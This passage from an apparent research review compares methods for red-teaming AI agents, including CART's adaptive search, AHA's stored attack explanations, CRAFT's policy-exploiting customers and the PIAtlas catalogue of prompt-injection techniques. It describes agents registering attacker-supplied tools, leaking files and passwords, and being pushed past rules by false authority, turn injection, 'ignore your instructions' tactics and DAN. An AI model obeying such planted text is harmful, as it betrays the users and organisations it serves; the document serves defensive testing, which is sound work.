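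ThreatForest produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application on seven sample applications, more than most teams would write by hand. A panel of judging models scored the trees and threats between 0.63 and 0.68 out of 1. ThreatForest did worse at matching its attack steps to catalogues of known techniques, and the panel found only 29% of those matches defensible. Leo and colleagues say experts need to review the output before anyone relies on it.

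Starting from the real system makes it harder to overlook a tool, but a model still has to generate the ways an attacker might use it. X-AgentRed has the same limitation, since an arrow missing from its map rules out every route that depends on it. Someone also has to update the map when, for example, an administrator gives the assistant access to another folder.

Testers can also add the failures they discover to the tree or map. In one X-AgentRed run, the agent got stuck because a database query lacked the required login. The program added the missing steps, and on the next attempt the agent posted details of the company's financial holdings to a channel with 214 members. Van hamme and colleagues point out that a tree is easy to update because each new technique has a particular place in it, and testers can see which goals the technique affects. Suppose a fuzzer finds that the office assistant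 can leak a file by attaching it to a calendar invitation. The company would add a leaf to the third step, and could then check whether the same leak works from the chat window, an email, a customer note and a shared document.

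## The case for combining fixed tests with adaptive search

Once the company has fixed the calendar leak, it should keep the attack that exposed the leak and replay it whenever the assistant changes. Software engineers call this regression testing. Many testers recommend using stored attacks to check for known failures and adaptive search to find new ones, then adding each attack the search finds to the stored set.

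Fuzzers already combine fixed tests with adaptive search. libFuzzer, from the LLVM compiler project, saves inputs that cause crashes along with those that reach new code. *Regression Greybox Fuzzing* examined 23,000 bug reports from Google's OSS-Fuzz service and found that code changes had introduced 77% of the bugs. The share rose from 20% for a project's first reported bug to 92% after a few hundred reports. These bugs may have been new rather than old ones coming back, so the finding supports searching again after each change as much as replaying old attacks.

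An agent's behaviour can also change without any change to its code, for example when the provider releases a new version of the model or someone edits the documents the agent searches. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, counts this instability among six main risks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends turning discovered attacks into automated tests that every new deployment must pass before release.

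### What to store

An attack on an agent may work only occasionally, whereas a picture file that crashes an image viewer will usually crash it every time. If an attack works 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 replays will all fail and the weakness will appear to be gone, even though nothing has been fixed. For an attack that works 25% of the time, the chance is only 0.3%. Testers should therefore replay each discovery on the vulnerable version first, to find out how often it works and how many replays they will need to check a fix.

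A stored attack can also stop working because one of its details no longer suits the assistant, even though the weakness remains. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) try to solve this in *Agent Hacks Agents* with a program, AHA, that records why each attack works, what condition it depends on, and what evidence would disprove the explanation. In one example, an attacker asks a coding agent for six routine edits to a configuration file, which together remove a security check. The recorded explanation is that individually harmless edits can together remove a control. If the original six requests fail, testers can use this explanation to write a new attack.

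AHA keeps an explanation only if at least three tests have confirmed it, at least one of them with a successful attack, and if

(*c* + 1) / (*n* + 2) ≥ 0.6,

where *c* is the number of confirmations in *n* conclusive tests. Three confirmations in four tests score 0.67 and qualify, while three in six score 0.50 and don't. Mao and colleagues tested the results on Claude Code and Codex, each running three different models. AHA wrote one attack for each new case and succeeded in 47.0% of them on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five other automated methods. The explanations also helped with repairs. On one benchmark, removing the conditions that the attacks depended on lowered the success rate by 41 percentage points.

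Success during the search poorly predicted which findings would be useful later. AHA includes a critic, a model that regularly audits the collection of findings for gaps and weak explanations. Removing the critic lowered success during the search only slightly, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered success on new cases by almost 18 points. So a company that stores every attack that once worked may build a large set that tests very little.

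A set built from past successes also can't give a fair overall success rate. *AgentRedBench* (2026) started with 1,731 draft scenarios and considered only the 648 in which an attack on Anthropic's Haiku had at least partly worked. It treats the success rates on its final 215 scenarios as upper bounds and relies only on the ranking of models. If the success rate of the stored attacks on the office assistant falls from 60% to 5%, the company has evidence that it fixed the weaknesses they exploited, or at least blocked those texts. Developers who can read the stored attacks may only block the texts, so testers should withhold some variants from them.

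### How CART chooses what to test

CART, which Microsoft Research published in September 2026, starts an adaptive search from a stored set of cases. Each run has a list of 12 risks, such as planted instructions or an agent that expands its own permissions. In each round, CART picks a risk and one of 12 strategies, and often retrieves a related stored case. An attacking model uses these and a summary of earlier results to write a new test, the target answers or acts, and a judge scores the result. CART then saves the test, the target's response, the verdict and the source of the idea, so testers can replay any discovery.

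After trying every risk once, CART chooses among them mainly by Thompson sampling, a method for dividing trials between options with unknown success rates. For each risk it draws a random number

*θ* ~ Beta(*f* + 1, *n* − *f* + 1),

where *n* is the number of tests so far and *f* is the number of failures. It then tests the risk with the highest draw. The Beta distribution represents the plausible values of an unknown probability. Its mean here is (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and it becomes narrower as results accumulate. If there were only three risks, their chances of being next would be as follows.

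| Results so far | Distribution | Mean | Chance of being tested next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 10 tests | Beta(4, 8) | 0.33 | 33% |
| No failures in 10 tests | Beta(1, 11) | 0.08 | 1% |
| No tests | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 66% |

The untested risk comes first most often because its failure rate could be anything from 0 to 1. One passed test would lower its mean to 0.33, the same as the first risk's, but its draws would still vary more.

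The rule counts failures without regard to severity, so a risk with many minor failures gets more tests than one with a rare failure that exposes the whole customer database. It also almost stops testing a risk after ten passed tests, although a weakness that shows up in 5% of tests has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten. CART offsets this a little by starting every fourth test from a stored case. It also instructs the attacking model to make each test differ from recent ones in at least three ways, such as the language, the job role or the type of document.

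Zhang and colleagues describe a run of 99 rounds on a chat model. The first 12 rounds tested each risk once and produced no failures. The first failure came in round 13. Of the 87 rounds after the first 12, 58 tested just two of the risks.

### CART against static replay

Zhang and colleagues compared CART with static replay on seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest comparison used 3,254 agent cases, most of them from two public benchmarks, with simulated tools for files, email, databases and other services. CART ran for 3,200 rounds, with Claude Opus 4.8 writing the tests and Gemini 3.1 Pro judging them. Static replay found almost no failures, while CART found substantial failure rates for every model. The gap was wider than in the paper's tests of text-only models. Most of CART's tests and failures on agents involved one weakness, which was that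 agents accepted new tools supplied by an attacker.

In a published pair of tests for this weakness, the stored version used a chat message that advertised an unverified tool for secretly diverting computing power, but also told the agent not to act on untrusted content or unvetted tools. The agent refused to use the tool. CART changed the test so that the user asked for a summary of a supplier's file, which contained a false claim of authority to register a new tool. The agent registered the tool. A content filter then blocked the agent's reply, so a judge who read only the reply would have missed the failure.

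CART moved the attack from the chat window to a file, which was a useful discovery. But it also removed a warning that had made the stored version unusually easy to resist. If many of the stored cases contained similar warnings, static replay was unlikely to find any weaknesses.

Fixed attacks did much better in tests by Mao and colleagues than in CART's. Mao and colleagues replayed the published attacks from three benchmarks. The attacks succeeded in 65% of cases against Claude Code and 55% against Codex on AgentHazard, and in 49% and 37% on DTap. The rates were low only on AgentDyn, at 11% and 5%. AHA did better than replay on AgentHazard and AgentDyn, but no better on DTap. CART's near-zero result for replay is therefore partly due to the particular cases it stored.

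Zhang and colleagues stress that CART's own failure rates aren't estimates of how often agents fail in real use, because the search deliberately concentrates on weak points. If two kinds of attack succeed 40% and 2% of the time, a test that tries both equally often would give a failure rate of 21%. A search that uses the first kind in nine-tenths of its attempts would give 36% for the same agent. Neither figure accounts for how often anyone would attempt these attacks on the real system.

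CART also defines failure broadly, and in the text-only tests its definition includes unsupported factual claims and refusals of harmless requests. On 760 cases from three benchmarks of harmful requests, these failures were common, while plain jailbreaks had one of the lowest failure rates. A higher total from CART therefore doesn't necessarily mean it got past more guardrails.

### Where the search found less

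Adaptive testing sometimes found less risk than replay. On the same 760 cases, Zhang and colleagues gave each failure a risk score of up to 5, based on its severity, reach, reproducibility and the judge's confidence, and gave every test without a failure a zero. In the three areas where both methods had results for all seven models, CART's average score was lower than replay's in eight of 21 comparisons. For following instructions correctly, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.52 under replay and 0.17 under CART. For proper use of tools, four models scored zero under CART, although replay had found some risk in each.

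The tests in each area differed in number and difficulty, so small gaps may mean little. But a company that dropped its fixed cases after adopting CART could have stopped detecting weaknesses it already knew about. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a report on 15 commercial models, contains a similar reversal. Attacks over several turns succeeded more often than single messages against Gemini 3 Pro and one version of Grok 4.1 Fast, by more than 54 percentage points, but less often against three of Amazon's Nova models.

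These reversals are the best evidence for keeping both methods. Zhang and colleagues compared search with replay but didn't test a combined programme against either method alone, so how to balance them is still a matter of judgement.

### Forty-nine pairs of attacker and judge

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the target fixed and changed the models that attacked and judged it. The target was Kimi K2.6 without tools, and the search started from 76 stored cases. Each of seven models attacked once with each of the seven as judge, for a total of 49 runs. The table shows each attacker's failure rates across the seven judges.

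| Attacking model | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.8% | 27.7% | 77.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.8% | 12.3% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3% | 16.7% | 34.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21.1% | 15.0% | 28.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 9.7% | 27.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.3% | 9.3% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 8.1% | 22.0% |
| None (static replay) | 2.9% | 0.0% | 5.5% |

The choice of attacker explained 73.9% of the variation between the 49 runs, and the choice of judge explained 5.6%. The remaining 20.5% came from particular pairings or from chance, which can't be separated because each pair ran only once. Without GPT-5.5's seven runs, the attacker explained about 40% of the variation and the judge about 22%.

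Running more cases wouldn't have made the failure rates agree. With GPT-5.5 as the attacker, the rate under each judge changed by at most 1.5 percentage points between 225 and 285 cases, but the rates ranged from 27.7% with Claude as judge to 77.0% with Gemini. A steady failure rate shows that the result of one particular test has stabilized, but another test of the same model may stabilize at a different rate.

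Differences in how strictly the judges score probably aren't the whole explanation. When the seven judges scored the same replayed cases, their failure rates were within 5.5 points of one another. Six models also reviewed 282 of Kimi's verdicts and agreed with 98.9% of them, though their instructions included the original verdict, which may have influenced them. In CART, however, the judge's scores also steer the search, so two judges with slightly different standards can lead it to different weaknesses.

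Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, found that the judge mattered less. They ran PAIR against chat models with different judges giving feedback during the attack, then had one independent judge score every attempt. Changing the feedback judge made almost no difference to the share of goals achieved within 25 attempts. A better judge helped only in picking out the most promising attempt. This suggests that a company can use a cheap judge during a search if it saves every attempt and has a better judge score them afterwards.

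The attacker mattered more in that study too. Across more than 600 attacker-target pairs, more capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. So if the company upgrades the model in its office assistant but keeps testing with an old attacking model, the failure rate may fall even if an up-to-date attacker could break the new assistant just as easily.

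### Comparing two vendors' tests

CART produced failure rates of about 10% and 77% for the same target with the same judge, using Claude Opus 4.8 as the attacker in one run and GPT-5.5 in the other. So if one security vendor reported 10% for the office assistant and another reported 77% for a competing product, the gap could come entirely from their choice of attacker.

A vendor's attack success rate is hard to interpret even when its toolkit includes many attack methods. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe a toolkit from the security company Dreadnode with more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scoring methods. They report a success rate of about 85% in jailbreak tests of Meta's model Llama Scout. That rate depends on which methods the testers combined and which goals they tested, so it can't be compared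 with another vendor's rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions for a fair comparison. The rates must measure the same thing, and they must measure it accurately. They describe a published comparison that broke the first condition, in which one jailbreak method had 392 chances at each goal and its rival had a single output. For the second, they show how a judge's errors change the result. If an attack really succeeds with probability *α*, the expected measured rate is

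*t* × *α* + *e* × (1 − *α*),

where *t* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *e* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Two systems could both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge could be right 80% of the time on each. But if *t* and *e* are 0.76 and 0.16 for the first system and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method.

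A company choosing between two assistants should have one vendor test both, using the same attacker, judge, starting cases and number of attempts. To compare two vendors, the company can have them test the same version of one assistant, then replay the attacks each vendor reports and count the distinct failures it confirms. Each vendor may find failures the other misses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark for agent security, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

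### An illustrative budget for the office assistant

Suppose the company can do at most 2,000 test runs before each major release, where a run is one conversation or one task with planted text. The split below is an example, and nobody has tested whether it is the best one.

| Part of the test | Runs | How the company uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted personas | 200 | 10 profiles, each taking a different route on the attack tree, with 20 runs each |
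| Adaptive search | 1,300 | 10 attempts on each of the tree's 26 routes, then 1,040 that CART's rule divides among the routes |
| Regression | 500 | 20 stored attacks with 20 replays each, plus 100 ordinary tasks |

The personas get the fewest runs because they are mainly for comparing versions and explaining the results to managers. The search gets the most runs, and it starts with ten attempts on every route so that it tests the email filter even if the chat window looks more promising. The ordinary tasks show whether a fix has stopped the assistant from doing its job.

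Before the first release there are no stored attacks, so the search can use those 400 runs as well. Once the company has stored 100 attacks, replaying each one 20 times would use up the whole budget. It can then merge attacks that exploit the same weakness and replay the oldest ones less often. After a small change, such as a new line in the system prompt, it might run only the regression tests. A new model from the provider calls for all 2,000 runs. If the agent gets a new tool, the company needs to add routes to the tree before the search begins.

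## Do adaptive attackers find more because they learn or because they try more often?

The budget for the office assistant allows 1,300 runs for the adaptive search and 200 for the personas. If every run had the same 1% chance of getting a customer's file out of the company, the search would succeed about 13 times and the personas about twice, even though neither was the better attacker. Many published comparisons have the same problem. Nasr and colleagues, for example, gave their search up to 800 attempts and compared it with a single fixed text. CART is an exception because it ran about as many tests as static replay. In the others, the adaptive attacker's higher success rate could come from what it learned, from the extra attempts, or from both.

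### What repetition achieves by itself

An attacker can succeed without learning anything, because a model's answers to the same prompt vary. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 prompts from a study that had compared 17 jailbreak methods and sent them unchanged to the chat model Llama 2 7B. They collected 50 answers to each prompt, at a setting that makes the model's output unusually random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak method in the original study had reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts. But many of the prompts were hardly harmful. One was a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. In the original study, Llama 2 answered 31% of the prompts at the first attempt.

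*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 50 requests that Llama 2 refused more firmly, and a judge scored how specific and convincing each answer was. By that standard, none of the requests worked when sent once, but half worked when sent 100 times each.

The same researchers compared a fixed attack, DeepInception, with an adaptive one, "rewriting", on another chat model, Vicuna. DeepInception wraps every request in the same science-fiction story, while rewriting keeps rephrasing a request that the model has refused. In the first comparison, DeepInception got one answer per request and succeeded 32% of the time, while rewriting got up to 25 answers and succeeded 64% of the time. When both were limited to five answers, DeepInception led by 50 percentage points. The limit also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may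 not explain the whole reversal. Even so, rewriting's original lead was not evidence that rephrasing works better than a fixed story.

Repeated attempts also help attackers against agents with tools. In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests in AgentDojo of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacker had five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% within 25. As in Anthropic's coding test, some goals were much harder to achieve than others.

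In a separate test, red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace, then tried them on the other tasks. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 11% for the best existing one. AgentDojo normally allows one attempt per case, so repetition during the test doesn't explain this gap. But CAISI doesn't report how many attacks the red teamers tried during development, or how much they learned from the agent's responses and how much they already knew.

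### Five attacks with equal limits

Researchers can reduce the problem by giving every attacker the same limits. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did this for five attacks that try to jailbreak a chat model over several messages. In their original settings, the attacks could exchange up to 50 messages with the target, and each had its own definition of success. The researchers then limited all five to ten exchanges with no restarts, and finally counted only successes that three different judges had confirmed. The table gives the results for 159 harmful goals against GPT-4o.

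| Attack | Original settings | Equal limits | Equal limits, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates, rose from fourth place to first. Chain of Attack fell from first to third. Much of its original lead came from extra attempts and a lenient judge.

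Reading the target's replies still seemed to help. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after seeing the previous answer, while the other three attacks plan their messages in advance. With equal limits and three judges, Crescendo and X-Teaming were the top two attacks on all four models tested. When the researchers replaced Crescendo's method of writing messages with the other attacks' methods, its success rate fell substantially.

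Having more strategies mattered less. Crescendo always follows the same plan, but its wording varies from run to run. After several runs, it succeeded about as often as X-Teaming did with a new strategy each time. Testers who have an LLM play Martin may therefore find weaknesses over several runs that one conversation misses.

### Fifteen rounds against a fresh target

Crescendo and X-Teaming adapt within a conversation. Adaptive attackers like PAIR also learn from one attempt to the next, and *Adaptive Adversaries* examines this learning more directly. For that paper, Jain, Hartmann and Li, at the company Lambda, wrote 21 scenarios in which an LLM does a job and an attacker controls part of its input. In one, the LLM decides whether a conference should accept a paper, and the attacker can put forged reviewer scores in the author's reply. In another, the LLM is a coding assistant whose input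 includes an earlier user's password.

The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the target's response and the score after each one. The target starts afresh each round, as the office assistant would if Martin opened a new chat after each refusal. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target. The researchers ran 945 battles, five for every combination of attacker, target and scenario. The table shows the share of battles the attackers had won by each round.

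| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

None of these targets called any tools. The attacker won if the target wrote something forbidden, such as an approval or a password. Five battles per combination are also too few to compare particular models on particular scenarios.

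The increase from round 1 to round 15 doesn't show whether attackers learned or just tried more often, because each extra round gave them both more information and another try. Attackers won 3 of the 945 battles in round 1 and 32 more in rounds 2 and 3, or about 1.7% of the unfinished battles per round. After that, the rate stayed below 1%. If attackers were only repeating their attempts, round 1 should have the most successes, because nobody has broken the easiest cases yet. The jump after round 1 therefore suggests that attackers used the first reply. However, round 1 may also have had few successes because attackers expected more rounds and started with a harmless question.

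### Attackers with and without memory

The researchers tested the effect of memory separately on three scenarios in which attacks worked more often than average. Some attackers could see their earlier attempts and the target's responses, while others saw neither. Each attacker had up to 15 attempts. The attackers with memory won 13 of 36 battles, and those without won none.

A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it depended heavily on one model. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker in 11 of the 13 wins, and GPT-5.4 won only 2 of its 18 battles with memory. In two of the wins, the target may not have failed, because it approved code that the attacker had already repaired. The attackers without memory also couldn't see their own earlier messages, so they may have sent nearly the same message 15 times. An attacker that kept a list of its attempts but never saw a reply might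 have done better than they did.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, separated these effects in a larger test. They trained an attacker to plant text in tool results at up to three points in the same task, revising its approach based on what the agent did in between. The agent used simulated tools and ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model. The test included 1,187 cases from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn. The researchers then removed some of the attacker's information.

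| Information available to the attacker | Planted texts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | 28.6% |
| Everything | 3 | 38.8% |
| Everything except the agent's latest behaviour | 3 | 36.8% |
| Feedback history from a different task | 3 | 36.0% |
| Everything except its own earlier texts | 3 | 35.8% |
| No feedback or history | 3 | 29.6% |

Three attempts without feedback achieved little more than one attempt with full information. This suggests that learning matters more than repetition, but the attacker without feedback was also at a disadvantage because it couldn't see what the agent had done before the first planted text.

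History from the wrong task recovered most of the gain, which is harder to explain. It should have been nearly useless if the attacker had mainly been learning about the agent's behaviour in the current task. The irrelevant history may have prompted the attacker to try something new, or the attacker may just do badly when part of its usual input is missing. Each version ran only once, so the differences of two or three points could be chance, unlike the nine-point gap between full feedback and none.

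In both experiments, memory helped when the number of attempts was the same. The benefit was much smaller in the larger one, which was also the one with tools.

### Other conditions that changed the result

Persistence may help an attacker less when the target also remembers earlier rounds. *Adaptive Adversaries* also tested Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker against all three models on three scenarios. It won 57.4% of battles when the target started afresh each round and 31.5% when the target could see the earlier rounds. Nearly all of the drop came from a scenario in which the target turns a meeting transcript into a list of tasks, where the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1. In the scenario with the earlier user's password, they fell only from 13 to 11. When the researchers also rewrote the attacker's instructions for a continuing conversation, its overall success rate fell to 14.8%.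 A company should therefore test Martin both in one long chat and in a series of new ones.

Using several attackers is another way to try more often. Against each target, the three attacking models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, but they fought three times as many battles. (The conference abstract of *Adaptive Adversaries* reports slightly different results, with an upper figure of 2.4.) The researchers counted any two attacks with different wording as distinct. The combined totals equal the number of battles won, so the count removed no duplicates. Claude Opus 4.6 alone broke 13 of the 21 scenarios, and the other two attackers added only two more.

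The researchers also saved 62 successful series of messages and replayed them unchanged. These worked again on the same model in 67.2% of trials, but on a different model in only 11.8%. Some decline was inevitable because the researchers had chosen attacks that had already beaten the first model, but the size of the drop suggests the attackers had found weaknesses specific to their targets. The one clear exception was that attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, whereas attacks developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

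Learning doesn't always get an attacker past a guardrail. In a test on six scenarios, researchers added a paragraph to the target's instructions telling it to trust the original material over later additions that contradict it. The attacker could still adapt for up to 15 rounds, but its overall success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In the two scenarios that relied on false authority, such as the forged reviewers' scores, its successes fell from 23 of 90 to none. Password leaks stayed at 18 of 45, which makes sense because the paragraph didn't address them.

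### Knowing the rules in advance

An attacker can also do better because it knows more before it starts. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing scripted personas with a more sophisticated attacker on an agent with tools. The agent handles airline bookings and must follow a written policy. An LLM plays a customer who wants something the policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket that doesn't qualify.

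Most of the customers use one fixed tactic each: pleading emotionally, insisting repeatedly, telling the agent to ignore its instructions, or using a well-known jailbreak called DAN ("Do Anything Now"). Another simply asks. All can respond to the agent for up to 30 turns, so they resemble Martin when an LLM plays him.

The researchers' own attacker, CRAFT, prepares before talking to the agent. One model finds the relevant parts of the airline's policy, another plans a false story that would satisfy them, and a third lists facts the customer should avoid mentioning. A fourth then conducts the conversation. The table shows results for 20 airline scenarios with four attempts at each, using GPT-4o as both customer and agent.

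| Customer's approach | Success rate per attempt | Scenarios broken within four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 70.0% | 85% |
| Emotional pleading | 50.0% | 65% |
| Telling the agent to ignore its instructions | 47.5% | 70% |
| Insisting | 47.5% | 65% |
| Simply asking | 42.5% | 60% |
| DAN | 35.0% | 50% |

Emotional pleading did only slightly better than simply asking, and DAN did worse. Four attempts with any fixed tactic broke no more scenarios than CRAFT broke in one attempt, on average. But CRAFT didn't learn from one attempt to the next, and it had no more attempts than the others. Its advantage came mainly from preparation. Its success rate per attempt fell to 46.6% without the model that plans the story, and to 55.0% without the model that reads the policy.

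CRAFT's lead varied a lot. When the agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, CRAFT succeeded 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.5% for simply asking. When the agent ran on GPT-4o, almost every attempt by either method failed in 30 retail scenarios where the agent had to verify the customer's identity before acting. CRAFT also had the full text of the policy, which a real customer might not, and the extra models added to its cost.

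The study is therefore good evidence that a customer who knows the rules is more dangerous than one who is just angry. A tester who reads the company's rules on handovers before writing Martin's story can give him some of the same advantage without building an adaptive attacker.

The number of attempts still mattered once CRAFT had its plan. Repeating the relevant parts of the policy before each of the agent's replies lowered CRAFT's success rate per attempt, but within four attempts CRAFT still succeeded in more than 80% of the scenarios on average across five models. A company that ran each scenario once would have overestimated how much the reminder helped.

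### A fair comparison

No published study seems to have tested scripted personas and adaptive attackers on the same tool-using agent with equal attempts, equal cost and the same judge. Researchers could run this test with a copy of the office assistant, a simulated mailbox and invented customer records. They would need at least four attackers that differ only in the information they can use.

| Attacker | Responds within a conversation | Remembers its earlier tactics | Remembers the assistant's earlier responses |
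|---|---|---|---|
| Martin with fixed lines | No | No | No |
| Martin played by an LLM | Yes | No | No |
| LLM that varies its tactics | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fully adaptive LLM | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the fully adaptive LLM with the one that only varies its tactics would show how much the assistant's earlier responses help the attacker. Comparing the LLM that only varies its tactics with the one playing Martin would show how much variety helps. The record of earlier tactics should leave out the attacker's full messages, because these would often reveal what the assistant had said.

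All four attackers need the same goals, entry points and knowledge of the company's rules. Otherwise, an adaptive attacker that can send email might beat a persona confined to the chat window for reasons unrelated to learning. The LLM that plays Martin should also run the adaptive attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend including simple repetition as a baseline for jailbreaks, so Martin with fixed lines should get as many attempts as the other attackers.

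Attackers that make the same number of attempts may still use different amounts of computing, because an adaptive attacker may call several models before each message. Damianakis and Psounis gave their attackers equal computing, 147 million generated tokens or 51 hours on a graphics processor, but didn't count training. One attacker in their comparison had already made about 90,000 calls to other models during its development, which they estimate would have taken 78 processor-hours.

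In a test of programs that search an agent's source code for weaknesses, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentXploit* that their program found and exploited 59.3% of known vulnerabilities, compared with 38.4% for OpenAI's Codex. When they gave Codex the same token budget, it reached 46.3%, which closed more than a third of the gap. A fair test of personas should therefore report results for equal attempts and again for equal resources, including the hours people spend writing the personas.

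The judge should check the simulated mailbox and records without being told which attacker was used. It should also be separate from any judge that gives the adaptive attacker feedback, since the attacker might learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. The scoring rules need to be fixed in advance. When *Adaptive Adversaries* applied a broader rule for leaked information to the same 945 battles, the number of wins rose from 108 to 152.

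The test would have to be fairly large. Suppose the LLM playing Martin wins 30% of its battles within 15 attempts and the fully adaptive LLM wins 40%. Researchers would need about 350 independent battles per attacker to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. With four attackers, that is up to 21,000 attempts, more than ten times the company's budget for a release but only about 1.6 times the 13,189 rounds that Jain, Hartmann and Li ran for their main test.

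## Does breaking an agent more often mean finding more kinds of failure?

Even a fair test would measure only how often each attacker breaks the office assistant. Suppose one attacker wins 40 of 100 battles, always by claiming that a manager approved the request. Another wins 25, using that claim and four other methods. The first attacker has the higher success rate, but a single new rule about approvals might stop all of its attacks. A company that tested only with that attacker would not learn about the other four methods.

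Automated attackers easily become this narrow. A program rewarded for each success gets more reward by repeating what has worked than by trying something that will probably fail. According to Damianakis and Psounis, OpenAI's GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against only one defending model.

### The weak point a test can miss

Damianakis and Psounis express the risk as an inequality. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the agent survives the best possible attacker who uses only technique *c*. If *C* is the set of all techniques and a test includes only some of them, *S*, then

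min_{c∈S} R_c ≥ min_{c∈C} R_c.

The agent's lowest survival rate across the techniques tested can be higher than its lowest rate across all techniques, but not lower. Suppose the office assistant survives false claims of authority in 90% of scenarios, instructions in a foreign language in 75%, and text formatted to look like a system message in 40%. A company that tests only the first two will put the assistant's worst result at 75% instead of 40%, and sending a thousand more false claims of authority won't correct the error.

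A real attacker could also use all three techniques, which might work on different scenarios. The assistant would then survive in at most 40% of scenarios, and in only 5% if no scenario were vulnerable to more than one technique.

Google seems to have found a gap of this kind. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in which Gemini 3.8 Flash faced an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts at each scenario. The model withstood the attacks in 60% of scenarios when the attacker could use any technique, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use "turn injection", which makes planted text look like a separate turn in the conversation. The unrestricted attacker could have done at least as well as the restricted one by using turn injection every time, so it evidently spent too many attempts on other techniques. Google rewards its red-teaming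 system for new techniques to discourage it from returning to what already worked, but Google hasn't published its list of techniques or said how many of them the system covers.

### A list of 34 techniques

To measure coverage of techniques, testers have to decide when two attacks count as different. There are about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), and most of the differences between them don't matter. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of prompt injection, proposes a classification called PIAtlas, which groups attacks by how the attacker constructs the text. It doesn't distinguish attacks by where the attacker puts the text, what they request in it or how they found it.

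PIAtlas has six classes, based on a simplified account of the decisions a model makes before it acts on an instruction. An attacker can influence each decision by changing one aspect of the text. The six classes contain 34 techniques, divided into 132 sub-techniques.

| What the attacker changes | Examples | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction itself | Overriding earlier instructions, presenting the goal as part of the user's task | 7 |
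| Its apparent source | Imitating a system message or structured data | 5 |
| How easily a filter can read it | Encoding the text, switching languages | 8 |
| The reason to comply | Claiming authority, appealing to emotion, inventing a pretext | 7 |
| The situation | Asking the model to play a role, tell a story or join a game | 4 |
| The form of the answer | Dictating how the answer begins, discouraging refusals | 3 |

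To compare the list with real attacks, Damianakis and Psounis combined 20 public datasets containing more than 440,000 attack instructions and labelled several thousand of them. The usual agent benchmarks covered only two to four of the six classes. In LLMail-Inject, a public contest against a working defence, attackers relied on false sources, disguised text and social pressure far more than benchmark writers did. However, only about 2% of the distinct attacks in two such contests succeeded, so the contests are better evidence of what attackers try than of what works.

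### AutoPI's broad and narrow searches

Damianakis and Psounis then built AutoPI, an attacker that uses PIAtlas to plan its search. For each AgentDojo scenario, it first tries AgentDojo's fixed template. It then has a model write one short injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques. If an injection fails, another model reads the record of the run and explains why, and AutoPI writes up to three new versions that use the same sub-technique. The full search takes up to 529 attempts and stops at the first success. AutoPI can also skip the sub-techniques and rewrite the template for up to 600 attempts.

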